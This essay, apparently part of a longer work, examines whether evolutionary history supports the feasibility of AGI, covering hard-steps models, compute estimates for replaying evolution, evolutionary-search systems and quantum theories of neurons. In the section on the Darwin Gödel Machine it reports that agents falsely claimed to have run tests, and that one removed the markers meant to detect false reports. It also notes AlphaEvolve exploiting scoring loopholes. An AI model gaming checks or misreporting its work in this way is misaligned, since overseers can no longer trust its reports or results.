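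The most relevant cases of repeated evolution are the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants. They suggest that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom add several qualifications, two of which concern luck that these animals may have shared. A lucky feature of the Earth's geology or position would have helped all of them. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs might be another piece of shared luck, if big brains could spread among birds and mammals only afterwards.

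Humans and octopuses also share a worm-like ancestor that already had a nervous system, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. A shared inheritance can be easy to miss. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with very different structures, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of early neurons could have made all later intelligence possible.

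The remaining doubt is whether it was hard for evolution to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's. A crow's brain might use methods that work well for a crow but don't scale up, just as a chess program can beat every human player and still be useless as a basis for general reasoning. Humans are the only living animals with human-level intelligence, but that might be true even if this step was easy. We have caused many extinctions and already occupy the role of dominant tool-user, which may have kept other species from taking the same step.

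### Why the date of our arrival matters

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our evolution suggests that intelligent life is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarises his reasoning before criticising it. Carter assumed that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers is unrelated to how long the Sun lasts, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed far less time, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. The remaining possibility is that it typically needs far more. On most planets the star would then burn out before intelligent observers evolved, and the rare successes would tend to come late in the time available, as ours did.

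*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the assumption that independent timescales seldom match. Of roughly 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of the Earth's one-year orbit. This example does not show that the timescales of life and the Sun are independent, and Carter's critics say they are not.

Carter's model divides the evolution of intelligence into steps. Easy steps happen soon enough on any suitable planet, so only the hard ones matter. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time $T$ and intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in a fixed order. Once step $i$ becomes possible, it has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ of happening per unit of time. Its expected waiting time is therefore $1/\lambda_i$, which for a hard step is much longer than $T$.

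With a single hard step, the probability density for its happening at time $t$ is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. Since $\lambda T$ is tiny, the exponential stays close to 1 throughout the habitable period and the density is nearly flat. In other words, the step is about equally likely to happen at any time. With $n$ steps, the density for a history in which they happen at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ is approximately

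$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n$$

This doesn't depend on the times, so all possible sets of dates are about equally likely on planets where every step succeeds. The dates behave like $n$ darts that someone has thrown at random at a line of length $T$ and then numbered from left to right. The darts cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, and by symmetry the pieces have the same average length. It follows that

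$$P(\text{all steps done by } t) \approx \lambda_1 \cdots \lambda_n \frac{t^n}{n!}, \qquad \text{average date of step } r = \frac{rT}{n+1}$$

The second formula contains no $\lambda$s, so on successful planets, a step that usually takes a hundred billion years occurs at the same average date as one that usually takes a billion times longer.

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking locks, a comparison Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. The locks' expected times range from 0.01 hours to 100 hours. In a typical success, the easy locks open almost at once, while the three slowest take about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Even if one lock took a million years on average, in successful attempts it would open in about the same time as the other hard ones.

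### Applying the model to Earth

When Carter first proposed the model, he thought the Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the expected time to about one billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter therefore raised his estimate of the number of hard steps to five if all our evolution took place on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

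The five-step version is easy to check. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, so with another billion years to come, $T$ is 5.6 billion. The average gap should be 5.6/6, or about 0.93 billion years. The table compares the predictions with the five most recent steps on Carter's list, in billions of years ago:

| Candidate hard step | Predicted date | Approximate date used by Carter |
|---|---|---|
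| Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.7 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Large animals | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Human civilisation | About now | Now |

The match is fairly good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the model's assumptions, individual dates would typically scatter by 0.8 to 1.1 billion years around their averages, so much larger mismatches would also have been consistent with the model. In addition, the people who proposed these steps already knew the fossil dates.

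The model is more useful for ruling out a large number of hard steps. Among planets that complete all $n$ steps, the fraction that finish by time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. If our evolution needed extraordinary luck, that luck was probably concentrated in a few steps.

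The model also suggests that few hard steps were recent. If our own arrival was the last of five, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.6 billion years. The chance that at least one of them came after our lineage split from the chimpanzees', about six million years ago, is then about half a percent. The chance is about 5 to 7% for the period since the first primates, and over 40% for the last 600 million years, which cover most of the history of nervous systems. The timing is some reason to think that primate evolution did not require several hard steps, but it is much weaker evidence about the evolution of brains as a whole.

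Even the first of these results depends on hard steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled catastrophes that can undo them. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps cluster towards the present. Several could then have occurred in the last 500 million years without anyone recognising them as hard.

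### How strong is the case for rarity?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable four steps were: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Nobody knows even roughly how long each would normally take, so they spread their initial probabilities evenly over orders of magnitude, from $10^{-14}$ billion years (about the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide) to $10^{10}$ billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions and corrected for the selection effect.

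Before the update, there was an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one in a hundred chance of completing all four steps in time. With one typical set of dates, the update reduced that to 0.03%. The probability that the chance is better than one in a trillion fell to 1.4%.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions, so they are weaker evidence against the evolutionary argument than they appear. The fossil dates rule out very short waiting times, but they can't distinguish long waiting times from extremely long ones, because the history of a planet where intelligence evolved would look the same either way. So most of the final probability falls on the long waiting times that the researchers allowed at the start. If they had capped each expected wait at about ten billion years, they would have found a 50% probability that intelligence had a better than one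 in a hundred chance of evolving.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such a low cap unreasonable. A transition might need a particular combination of many elements, and each additional two-way choice doubles the number of combinations to search. That is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, though it doesn't show that any actual transition worked this way. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes a similar result for the origin of life alone, where the single example on Earth is compatible with life being either nearly certain to arise or astronomically unlikely.

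Mills and colleagues dispute an earlier step in Carter's argument, his claim that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. They reply that for most of its history the Earth had too little oxygen for us. People need at least 53 to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere seems to have reached this reliably only about 400 million years ago. By that measure, the Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

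They also question whether steps that appear to have happened only once were improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out. Biologists long thought that the organelles plants use for photosynthesis had originated only once, from bacteria that an ancestor had absorbed. Then an amoeba was found that had acquired similar structures independently, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may fill the available niche and prevent others from following.

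Carter had already considered oxygen and argued that, because living things produced it, its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, its build-up may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if it wasn't, the hard-steps model would survive in a geological form. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which intelligence was impossible until oxygen levels were high and vertebrates lived on land. They still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving was less than one in a trillion, although this again depends on their very wide range of waiting times.

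Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their explanation also leaves about 400 million years between sufficient oxygen and the first humans, so we can't use it to estimate how probable our kind of brain was once the air was breathable. But they do show that humans' late arrival is not, by itself, good evidence of an extraordinary fluke. Astronomers may be able to test the two views by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on planets like Earth, the early steps were probably not hard.

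### Which kinds of rarity would matter to an engineer?

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives a mixed picture, offering "perhaps moderate support". Under SSA, they say, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but it rules out many particular ways that could be true, especially those in which the difficulty came after nervous systems appeared. They think this period is the most relevant to AI.

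Carter's two original candidates for hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", show why the period matters. If all the luck was in the genetic code, life is rare in the universe, but AGI is no harder to build because computers don't need genes. Complex cells appear on many lists of hard steps, but engineers who already have chips and a power supply can skip them too. Sex made evolution faster by combining genes from different individuals, but a programmer can combine parts of two designs whenever they like.

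A rare breakthrough in brain evolution would be more worrying. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) pairs the genetic code with symbolic language, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe one way language could have been a fluke. It might depend on a specific combination of gene variants that bring no benefit separately, so selection could not have favoured them one at a time. Attempts to evolve intelligence in a computer could meet the same obstacle, but other kinds of engineering might not, since people can use theory and foresight. Shulman gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. If intelligence was a fluke, we have one less reason to expect AGI to be feasible, but that doesn't prove AGI is infeasible.

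The evidence is weakest against a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom raise in a footnote. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with life, but the first design usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. It still spreads and occupies the niches that a better design would need, which blocks further progress. Earth would then be one of the few planets where the first design happened to be good. The octopus isn't evidence against this, because its nervous system has the same ancient origin as ours. The timing of evolution on Earth isn't evidence against it either, because the lucky step would have caused no delay.

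AI researchers could get stuck on a design like that too, but they can abandon it and try another, which an established lineage of animals cannot easily do. They can also study the design that worked and, if the emulation argument is right, copy it.

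## Can those evolutionary pressures be recreated?

The most direct way to recreate the pressures behind human intelligence would be to rerun evolution on a computer. If a simulation included every animal that ever had a nervous system, along with everything that fed or killed it, engineers wouldn't need to know which pressures had mattered. Shulman and Bostrom considered a less ambitious version, in which engineers leave out whatever they can while keeping the evolutionary search as powerful as natural selection. Whether either version is feasible depends on how much computing it would take.

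### The price of a full replay

FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, while FLOPS is the number it performs per second. A slow computer can do as many FLOP as a fast one if it runs for longer.

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons. Testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation, and testing a brain means running it. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. This is a high estimate, because many small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives $10^{25}$. Humans barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of us, with under $10^{18}$ neurons altogether.

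The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power than the Hodgkin–Huxley model, while treating groups of neurons as single units takes 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple model.

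Finally, they supposed that engineers want to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron takes $c$ FLOPS, the computer needs

$$10^{25} \times c \times 10^{9} = c \times 10^{34} \ \text{FLOPS}$$

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't. Their lowest estimate for simulating a neuron is 1 FLOPS, which gives $10^{34}$. Getting $10^{31}$ would require 0.001 FLOPS per neuron.

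Multiplying by the number of seconds in a year, about $3 \times 10^7$, converts these speeds into total FLOP. The total doesn't depend on the one-year schedule, since a computer ten times slower would do the same work in ten years.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{42}$ |
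| Very simple neurons | $10^3$ | $10^{37}$ | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | $1.2 \times 10^6$ | $10^{40}$ | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Neurons with many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ | $4 \times 10^{50}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

The correction matters for their conclusion that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not be enough for a replay. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate multiplies computing power by about $10^{15}$, which would bring the supercomputer to $10^{31}$ FLOPS, the bottom of the published range. With the corrected figure, the supercomputer would still fall short by a factor of a thousand, so their conclusion holds.

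### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model of 2020 contains a similar estimate, called the evolution anchor. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumed that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time. At 10,000 FLOPS each, they performed $10^{25}$ FLOPS together. She put the time since the first neurons at roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, which gives

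$$10^{25} \ \text{FLOPS} \times 10^{16} \ \text{seconds} = 10^{41} \ \text{FLOP}$$

The number $10^{25}$ appears in both calculations by coincidence. It counts neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation and operations per second in Cotra's. Her total is close to the smallest total in the table, $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP. The published low end of $10^{31}$ FLOPS would have given $3 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP, about 300 times lower than hers.

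Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world rather than by whether it matches people at cognitive tasks. She didn't expect it to require as much computation as evolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to her model, she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Most of her other estimates fall between $10^{28}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP. The evolution anchor has influenced people mainly as an upper bound. Sempere, for instance, accepts that using as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence.

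No AI developer has come close to that ceiling. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known size, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Newer models have probably passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly $10^{27}$ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates about the same for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If $10^{27}$ is the current record, Cotra's figure is a hundred trillion ($10^{14}$) times larger.

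The estimate for Mythos assumes a data centre with a peak of $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPS, running at 40% of that peak. The data centre would take about three months to train the model and about 20 trillion years to perform $10^{41}$ FLOP.

In 2022, Epoch AI found a gap of about 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the evolution anchor and the compute used to train Google's PaLM model, $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The gap has since narrowed to about 14. Training compute has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020 and at that rate would reach $10^{41}$ FLOP in 20 years, but it is very unlikely to keep growing so fast for so long. Cotra assumed that computing would become about a million times cheaper before the improvement levelled off. If that happened from today's prices, spending would have to rise by the remaining factor of $10^8$. A training run that costs \$100 million today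 would then cost $10^{16}$ dollars, nearly a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

Some of Cotra's assumptions have proved too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis by a critic named Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. But a few years of faster growth make little difference to a gap of 14 orders of magnitude. To evolve intelligence, engineers will have to use far less computation than nature did.

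### What engineers could leave out

Most natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence. Cells had to evolve the molecules that give them energy, and this may account for a large share of all the selection that has ever happened on Earth. Engineers can skip this step because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom also point to immune systems and parasites, which keep evolving in response to each other without becoming more intelligent. An attempt to recreate the evolution of intelligence could also skip organisms without neurons. These include about $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, roughly 500 billion for every insect.

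Evolution was also inefficient when it did work on brains. It favoured intelligence only when intelligence helped an animal leave descendants, whereas engineers can reward it directly. Every generation produces mutations that have killed their carriers many times before, because natural selection has no record of past failures and can't use the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones. A program can record its failures and use them to predict which changes aren't worth testing.

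Evolution can also reach dead ends. Suppose an animal's brain is better than all slightly different brains but much worse than one with a very different layout. Selection will preserve the existing layout, because every path to the better one begins with a step that makes the animal less fit. Engineers can accept temporarily worse designs or jump to very different ones. They can also set a series of tests, each only slightly harder than the last, so that the search always has a next step within reach.

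Shulman and Bostrom say they don't know how much computation all this would save, and that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A saving of five or ten orders of magnitude would still leave every row of the table far beyond the largest training run, but if engineers save 25, even simulating the most detailed neurons in the table becomes feasible. Someone who relies on this version of the evolutionary argument therefore needs a reason from outside evolutionary history to expect a large saving.

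Engineers could save computation if they started with a machine as capable as an australopithecine and repeated only the last four million years of human evolution. Cotra estimates that the human brain runs at about $10^{15}$ FLOPS. Ten million such brains running for four million years would perform about $10^{36}$ FLOP, which is probably an overestimate, since early brains were smaller. This is five orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total but still a billion times more than the largest training run, and engineers would first have to build the starting machine.

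Another of Cotra's estimates, the genome anchor, suggests a larger saving, which comes from searching more efficiently. Evolution tests random changes to genes. The standard method for training neural networks instead uses calculus to work out, after each test, how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its score. Together, these results are called the gradient. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, trying a change to each one separately takes a million tests, whereas computing the gradient takes only a few times as much work as a single test.

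The genome anchor assumes that engineers use gradients to search for something about as complex as the human genome. According to Epoch AI, this gives a median of about $10^{33}$ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. This difference is perhaps the closest thing to a number for the saving that Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate. But the $10^{33}$ figure is quite speculative, because it extrapolates from how today's much smaller networks learn, and it is still a million times the compute used in the largest training run.

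### How realistic would the artificial world have to be?

The estimates so far cover only brains. Sempere objects that a simulation of evolution also has to include the animals' surroundings, because nobody can predict what a neuron will do without knowing what stimuli it receives. Similarly, a program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

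Simulating the environment could add almost any amount of computation. Sempere estimates that the video game *Minecraft* needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPS. Running one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is negligible next to $10^{41}$. But one *Minecraft* world could not hold $10^{21}$ worms. A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* pointed out that if the environment got as much compute as all the brains, each worm's share would be only 10,000 FLOPS. Giving every worm a decent graphics card instead would increase the total ten-million-fold, to about $10^{48}$ FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much. If only ten billion human-sized creatures needed surroundings, the smaller amount of compute would give each of them nearly photorealistic graphics.

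*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and argues that Cotra's ceiling may be far too low. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* collects criticisms of this kind and their estimates, including $10^{45}$ FLOP for a simulation of the whole Earth based on thermodynamics and $10^{60}$ FLOP for one that tracks its molecules. If the molecular figure were right, evolving intelligence in a computer would be hopeless.

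Shulman and Bostrom considered a sceptic who insists on this level of realism. They thought the most natural environment was unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. An artificial environment could select for the abilities engineers want, such as abstract reasoning, and ignore others, such as fast reflexes. They also considered letting simulated creatures control robots in the real world, so that the physics wouldn't have to be simulated. But robots can't run faster than real time, so it might take millions of years to repeat the important developments.

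Another reason to doubt that the molecules matter is that an environment can select for intelligence only through differences that an animal's behaviour can respond to. A monkey has to know whether a branch will hold its weight, but it can't respond to the positions of the atoms in the wood. So a simulation can be crude wherever no creature could notice the difference. The molecules mattered a great deal for digestion and disease, but engineers hope to leave those out.

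The sceptic has a stronger case about variety. Animals in a real forest keep meeting problems that no one designed, and a programmer who builds a simple world may leave out most of them without realising. Creatures that evolved there might do very well in that world but be useless outside it. One possible remedy is to have the creatures compete and cooperate with each other, which can give them an unlimited supply of new problems. This adds little computation because the simulation has to run their brains anyway.

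### How engineers create a selection pressure

An evolutionary algorithm is a search program that imitates natural selection. It usually works like this:

1. **Variation.** The program begins with a set of candidates, such as neural networks with random connections. It makes copies of them with small random changes, and may combine parts of two candidates to make a third.
2. **A fitness test.** Each candidate attempts a task and receives a score. This is the artificial counterpart of surviving and reproducing.
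3. **Selection.** High-scoring candidates supply most of the next generation. Many programs also keep some unusual candidates with lower scores, in case their descendants turn out to be useful.
4. **Repetition.** The program goes back to the first step, often for thousands of generations.

If the task stays the same, the pressure to improve disappears once the candidates have mastered it. Competition can prevent this. When candidates are scored on beating each other, every improvement on one side makes the test harder for the other, without the programmer having to design harder tests. But competition doesn't guarantee progress, because the candidates can cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors might if each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last move. Researchers often deal with this by also making new candidates play against old ones.

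The best-known demonstration of competitive pressure is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a simple world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward if no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received a reward if one could. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents could also lock objects in place so that the other team couldn't move them, but they received no reward for using the objects.

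Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. Then the hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes and build shelters. The seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, so the hiders began locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. The seekers then surprised the researchers by climbing onto a box and "surfing" it to the shelter, which was possible because the simulator let agents move a box while standing on it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock up the boxes too.

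The agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolution, with gradients used to adjust their networks after each batch of games. The experiment did recreate an arms race, and it showed that a simple reward and a rival can produce tool use without a realistic world. The results were narrow, though. In separate tests of abilities such as memory, counting and navigation, experience of hide-and-seek gave the agents only a modest advantage, and only on some tests. Box surfing supports both sides of the argument about realism. The agents found a strategy that nobody had planned, as one hopes they will in an open-ended contest, but it works only in a faulty simulation.

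Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, made the broader case for this kind of research in *AI-GAs* (2019). He argued that researchers who design each component of an intelligent system by hand may never find all the components or work out how to combine them. He proposed that they instead build an "AI-generating algorithm", a simple process that produces general AI by itself, as evolution on Earth did. It would need to search for network designs and learning methods, and invent the environments in which the systems learn. Inventing environments bears on the history objection because, if nobody knows which circumstances favour intelligence, perhaps a program can search for them.

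Clune had already helped to build a small example. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses while the program varied the courses. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tried walkers from one course on another. Some of the resulting courses were too difficult for walkers trained on them from the beginning, but walkers that had trained on other courses first could cross them. The earlier courses that helped sometimes didn't resemble the final one. This illustrates the history objection's central claim, that success can depend on a long sequence of circumstances that nobody would think to plan. In this case a program found the sequence, though the walkers learned only to walk.

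### Evolving programs with language models

More recent systems replace random mutation with a language model, which reads a candidate program and suggests a change. Most random changes to a program stop it from working, but a model trained on a lot of human-written code can suggest changes that have a reasonable chance of helping.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates automatically. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from its database and prompts Google's Gemini models with them and their scores to produce an improved version. It runs and scores the new version, adds it to the database, and repeats the process. The database keeps a variety of good programs rather than only the best one, so that the search doesn't narrow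 too early to a single approach.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method the researchers knew took 49 and was based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969. The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Inside Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up part of the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

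Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that it usually rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on several. The researchers had to design the scoring programs carefully, because AlphaEvolve would exploit any loophole that gave a high score without solving the problem. Natural selection avoids this, because an animal can't fake having descendants. Engineers selecting for intelligence need a test that is just as hard to cheat, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

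The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to the program that does the improving. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system begins with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that lets it read files, edit them and check its work. The agent edits its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into an archive with its score on a programming test. The system then picks another parent from the archive, favoring agents that scored well or have had few descendants. It can return to an old agent if the latest ones lead to no improvement.

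After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and began to generate several solutions and choose between them. Scores were lower without the archive, and also when the part that makes the edits could not improve. So both the variety of candidates and the self-modification seem to have helped.

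Some of its agents also cheated by reporting tests they hadn't run. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false reports.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is tested on coding and improves itself by coding, so an agent that does better on the test is likely to be better at making further improvements. Most evolved systems, such as a program selected for reviewing scientific papers, lack this advantage. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to overcome the problem with agents that contain both the code for doing their task and the code for producing better agents, and can rewrite both. The researchers tried the system on coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics. The system did better than versions without self-improvement or an archive.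 Some changes to how it made improvements, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, also helped when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task.

### How much of the work does selection do?

These results are impressive, but they don't show that artificial selection can produce intelligence from scratch. AlphaEvolve and similar systems generate mutations with language models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. Natural evolution had no comparable source of mutations.

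Some experiments help separate the contributions of the evolutionary loop and the language model. The AlphaEvolve team got worse results when it removed the loop, so that the models kept working from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when it used only a small language model. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked in a similar way with a weaker model and needed millions of suggestions, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands. A better source of variation therefore seems to have cut the number of trials about a thousandfold, although other parts of the system also changed.

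That is the sort of saving that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for. But the comparison leaves out the resources used to train the language model and to produce the human text it learned from. A critic who thinks that intelligence needed our particular evolutionary history can say that the training data still contains that history. The objection would then be about where engineers get their starting material, and would no longer imply that they can't get it.

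In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection changed the code around the language model, while the model's internal settings stayed fixed. The improved code also helped when the researchers connected it to other language models, so it wasn't merely compensating for one model's quirks. Still, the agents had found better ways to use an intelligence that was already there, much as a better-organised workshop can let a mechanic repair twice as many cars without learning anything new.

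All of these systems also depend on a quick automatic test. Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to this, because a computer can check a construction or run a piece of code. No comparable program can judge whether someone has comforted a friend well or sensed that a negotiation was going wrong, skills that people acquire over years of dealing with others. Human judges could do the scoring, but too slowly for a search that needs millions of evaluations. Simulated people could do it faster, but engineers would first need simulations that react as people do. The worry about recreating the right pressures still has some force here, because an AGI would need these social skills too.

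The hide-and-seek agents and the two-legged walkers learned without human examples, so they are clearer evidence about selection pressures, but they are much further from general intelligence. Researchers still chose the physics, the rewards and the kinds of object, and the agents explored the possibilities those choices allowed. To show that engineers can recreate the pressures that produced human intelligence, someone would have to start with untrained systems in an artificial world and end up with abilities that carry over to very different problems. The largest training runs, at $10^{27}$ FLOP, are big enough for a serious attempt, but AI companies have used them for models that learn from human data, which has so far been a much cheaper way to produce useful abilities.

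## Do neurons use quantum effects to think?

Engineers who want to emulate a brain must decide which of its physical processes to include. A model that covers only voltages and chemical reactions would leave out something important if neurons also compute with delicate quantum states.

The main difficulty for this idea is how briefly coherence lasts. It can contribute to a thought only if it lasts until something in the neuron responds to it. A neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second, and speech and deliberate movement take longer. In warm, wet tissue, contact with the surroundings usually destroys coherence, a process called decoherence, long before a neuron can fire.

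Two proposals are detailed enough to check. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think the quantum states are in protein filaments inside neurons, and they offer this mainly as a theory of consciousness. The physicist Matthew Fisher thinks the nuclei of phosphorus atoms could hold such states and influence when neurons fire.

### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Penrose and Hameroff developed their theory, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, in the mid-1990s. It concerns microtubules, the hollow protein filaments that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. A microtubule is about 25 nanometres wide, and its wall usually consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules help cells keep their shape and act as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, propose that they also do the following:

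1. Each tubulin has a dipole, which is a separation of electric charge or its magnetic equivalent, and the dipole can point in either of two directions. These act like the 0 and 1 of a computer, except that a tubulin can also be in a superposition, meaning in both states at once.
2. Neighbouring tubulins affect each other's dipoles, and many of them become entangled. Entangled objects share a single quantum state, so nobody can fully describe one without the others. This state may spread to other neurons through gap junctions, which are openings between adjacent cells.
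3. While a neuron adds up the signals it receives, the shared state evolves as a quantum computation.
4. The state then collapses, leaving each dipole pointing one way. The resulting pattern influences whether the neuron fires, and the collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

Hameroff and Penrose think that the standard account of neurons, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, leaves room for quantum effects. In the model, a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a narrow threshold, but they cite recordings from awake animals in which the threshold varied from one firing to the next. This suggests that the model is missing something, but not that the missing factor is quantum.

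The unusual part of the theory is its explanation of the collapse. When physicists measure a superposition, they find only one of the possible states, and they disagree about why. Penrose thinks that gravity is responsible. An object in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and he holds that this is unstable. On average, the superposition lasts for a time

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

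Here $E_G$ is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in a superposition of two positions, $E_G$ is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart, from the same position to those two positions, against their gravitational attraction. Superpositions of heavier objects or more widely separated positions therefore collapse sooner. According to Hameroff and Penrose, an isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years, whereas a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than $10^{-43}$ seconds.

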